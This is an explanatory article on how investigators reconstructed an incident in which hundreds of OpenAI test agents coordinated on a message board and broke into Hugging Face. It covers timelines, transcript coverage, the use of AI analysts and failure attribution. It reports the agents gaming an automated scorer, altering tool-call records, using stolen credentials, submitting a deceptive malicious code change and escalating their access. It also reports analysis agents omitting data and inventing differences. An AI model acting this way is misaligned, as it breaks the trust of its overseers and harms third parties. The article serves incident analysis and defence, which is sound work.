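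OpenAI says that behaviour like this doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It plans to make unauthorised coordination between runs a reason to escalate. A list of alerts and staff observations sorted by system would have been simpler and might also have helped, since it would have grouped the signals of May, 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, which all involved Artifactory. OpenAI's new alert targets should speed up the response to each signal, but somebody still has to connect the signals.

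### Linking the two investigations

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had not yet determined which model powered the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, asking as a possible victim.

Nothing in the 19 July alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection only through the credentials it found the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its own responsibility while trying to get the credentials revoked.

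Matching credentials were not conclusive, because two attackers can steal the same ones. Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its own investigation, the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the outside storage account. If Hugging Face already had the hostname on 17 July, exchanging hostnames and account names that day might have revealed the link three days sooner. Companies can routinely exchange these details, and they can compare keyed hashes of credentials so that neither side has to disclose the credentials themselves.

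Linking records to individual agents was harder within OpenAI. Many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so investigators had to rely on the names agents gave themselves in messages, which could be misleading. The outside researchers at first thought one recurring name referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their last visit that it belonged to an agent.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

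According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to sort important security signals from routine activity, and it detected the break-in by correlating those signals. The company then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real effects from decoys.

Noqta reports that the safety guardrails of hosted models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack records, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own hardware. The outside researchers at OpenAI also ran into filters against cyberattacks until OpenAI gave them unfiltered access. A response team should therefore check in advance that it has a model that will analyze attack records.

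*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a technical timeline that Hugging Face later published. The timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Its main source was logs from a code sandbox that the attackers had used, which investigators matched to shell commands and to records from Hugging Face's own platform. The count includes only recovered actions, so the true number could be higher.

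noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the actions for each day:

| Date | Recovered actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

According to OpenAI's timeline, the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production server came at 04:38 on 11 July. Before that day, the agents were mostly working through other organisations' systems, and more than a quarter of the recovered actions date from this period. Hugging Face's logs probably contained little of this activity, which made the sandbox logs especially valuable.

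Hugging Face also had a limited view of the attack. Its timeline attributes the actions to "the agent", but the outside researchers counted about 700 agents. Agents that share a sandbox and stolen credentials can look like a single attacker to the victim, and only the operator's records can separate them.

### The outside inquiry

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found over three visits totalling six days. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

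The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The copy had 1.2 million entries, but about 87% of them were pieces of some 5,900 files that agents had split up. Counting entries would therefore have exaggerated the agents' communication about seventeenfold.

Agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster running Artifactory by 19 July, so they might have been able to change or delete messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion in their transcripts, but these ended on 13 July. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, though they can't rule it out.

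Earlier messages were harder to recover. OpenAI told the researchers that starting a new instance on 6 July had erased the previous board. OpenAI had preserved the old instance's storage, but the researchers received only one transcript from before the change.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had received the current time, for instance by running a command that prints it. They then estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. For step *k*, between step *a* at time *t*ₐ and step *b* at time *t*_b, the estimate is:

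```
t_k = t_a + (k − a)/(b − a) × (t_b − t_a)
```

Suppose the tester's transcript gives a time of 14:01 for step 10 and 14:11 for step 20. Spacing the steps evenly would put step 15 at 14:06. But if step 12 was a test run that took nine minutes, step 15 happened after 14:10.

To measure the error, the researchers removed known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any. As a separate check, OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were off by at most a few minutes.

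Timestamp errors of a few minutes hardly affect a chart of activity by hour, but they can reverse the apparent order of two agents' discoveries. Some agents seemed to have altered tool-call records before the method that spread on the board had appeared, and Wijk and colleagues mention inaccurate times as one possible reason.

Two accurate times can also differ because they refer to different events. OpenAI dates the first write to the new message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the start of the main board at about 23:00. The agent that started it had spent about seven hours creating test entries before it wrote a message for others, so OpenAI may have counted the first test entry as the first write. A timeline should therefore define each event and give its time.

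### Measuring coverage

An investigator can estimate how complete one source is by taking a random sample from another and checking how much of it appears in the first. Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one.

On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of the 100 messages they sampled, 15 concerned Hugging Face, but they could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then collected 1,196 transcripts with a simpler search for any ExploitGym run that mentioned the board's location.

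With the larger set, the researchers sampled another 100 messages:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. Most of the difference came from transcripts that ended early and from container resets, which erased part of an agent's history.

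With 93 successes in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Agents also exchanged messages outside the board. OpenAI estimates that this copy contained at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. If both estimates are right, the transcripts contain the origin of roughly 88% of that communication (0.93 × 0.95). Neither figure includes messages sent through other services, and no sample can include a message missing from its source.

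The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the coverage. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully altered some tool-call records. If they had stopped at 30% coverage, they might have reported that nobody had found any successful alterations.

How investigators select records matters as much as how many they select. A search for signs of the intrusion finds the agents that investigators already suspect. The search for the board's location also found agents that had only read or written messages, and the researchers needed to include those agents to see how the attack spread.

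### A suspect as analyst

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and produced over a thousand pages of analysis.

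About 5% of the agents in the incident were also running GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest used an internal research model that the researchers could not query. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysis agents could have made errors, adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, or deliberately misled the researchers. The researchers noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have detected any.

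They found that one analysis agent had left out a large amount of data and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a more worrying case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious draft change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change.

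The researchers still think they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. A team in the same position can reduce the risk by asking a model from another developer the same questions and having people read the passages where the answers differ. It can also plant transcripts with known misconduct, as in tests of a live monitor, but people still need to read a random sample.

### Altered tool-call records

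The researchers found that agents had altered some tool-call records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to spot. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed at least one alteration they knew about, and more careful ones would be harder to find.

The agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to mislead an automated scorer they expected to read their transcripts. OpenAI's version of the test had no scorer that read transcripts. The researchers found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people.

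OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-call records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the altered results in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The graders and monitors may read logs other than those transcripts. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had recorded it, which would agree with the outside researchers, who found no successful edits of that kind up to 13 July. OpenAI could settle this by specifying which logs it means.

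Until then, an investigator should treat a tool result in a transcript only as evidence of what the harness received, and should check it against system events. Even a tamper-evident log can contain results that were false when recorded.

### Causes and remaining uncertainty

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). The agents' transcripts support a causal explanation, since many agents began looking for ways to cheat after concluding that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board.

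The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The second explanation seems stronger, because the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers before the attack began.

The agents' behaviour is only part of the cause. People also decided to let a run continue in June and to resume testing in July. An investigator who read only transcripts would miss those decisions, so the evidence should include alert tickets, staff messages and approvals.

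Wijk and colleagues leave several questions open. A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the researchers don't know why. The fall in activity afterwards is therefore no evidence that the agents had lost interest. A table can help readers see how firmly the records support each finding:

| Finding | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
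| About 1,200 agents used the board | Board entries matched to transcripts | Some transcripts may be missing |
| About 700 joined the attack | A model's classification of the transcripts | Classification errors |
| No agent erased earlier transcript entries by 13 July | Searches found no successful case | A successful erasure might leave no trace |
| An outside process ended many runs on 12 July | Many stopped at the same time | Nobody has identified the process |

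### The terms of the inquiry

Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the free credits. OpenAI agreed from the start that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They received unredacted transcripts and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but had to request data instead of retrieving it themselves.

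OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and how it handled the incident. This is the most serious limitation, because OpenAI is the only source for why nobody connected the signals sooner. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

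An outside reader could also object that the researchers depend on companies' willingness to invite them. They acknowledge knowing that a critical report might discourage other developers from allowing such inquiries, and that this influenced how they drafted and redacted theirs. They stand by their conclusions and think the exercise sets an excellent precedent.

The record of the visits partly supports the researchers. They pointed out in early drafts that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI provided more. But OpenAI could have refused, and the researchers could not have compelled it. A stronger arrangement would let investigators choose the period, draw their own samples from the original storage and publish a list of the requests the company refused.

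### Notifying those affected

Investigators can list the affected parties by searching the records for every outside account, address and credential that the agents used. In this case the list went beyond Hugging Face. The agents had stored files in an account belonging to a user of another company's service, and they had broken into an application that a customer ran on the cloud provider Modal. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. Account holders still need to know that agents used their accounts or applications, even if the provider's systems are intact.

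OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of Artifactory, about one flaw on 6 July, the day after the outage investigation began. On 20 July it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved, and it made the incident public the next day. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, before it knew who was responsible. It listed what it had confirmed, such as access to some internal datasets and credentials, and said it was still assessing whether partners' or customers' data was affected.

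That is a good model for a first notice. The notice should give the times, accounts, addresses and credentials involved, so the recipient can search its own logs, and it should separate confirmed facts from suspicions. For the library job, the company could tell the owner of the unlisted address when the connection happened and how much data it involved, even before knowing what the data contained.

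### Finding the agent and step at fault

Most investigations concern smaller failures, such as a library update that breaks a web service. Automated failure attribution uses software, usually a language model, to read the record of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. Wang and colleagues include failure diagnosis among the main uses of agent logs, but conclude that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence.

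The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

```
(i*, t*) = the pair (i, t) with the smallest t such that
           the original run fails, and
           the run succeeds if agent i's step t is corrected
```

Suppose the coordinator chose a faulty version of the library and the tester then skipped the test that would have revealed the fault. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, and the definition selects the coordinator's choice because it came first. An engineer might reasonably blame the tester, whose job was to catch such faults. The step that the definition selects isn't always the best one to change.

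Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best results in the original paper were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. TRAIL, also from 2025, has 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 11% at identifying both the location and the type of the errors. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

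Results from 2026 are higher, but they come from related tasks that measure different things. Liu and colleagues' system correctly traced an action to its source in nearly two-thirds of cases. Wijk and colleagues' analysis agents found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. Tracing a message is easier than finding the step that caused a failure, because the message's text usually appears in its author's transcript, while nothing in a transcript marks a step as the cause.

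A team can test whether a suspected step caused the incident by replaying the run live several times with that step corrected, though correcting an earlier step might have the same effect. This works for the library job, where the result depends on two agents and a few steps. It would work poorly for the Hugging Face incident, because hundreds of agents built on each other's discoveries and correcting any one agent might have changed little.
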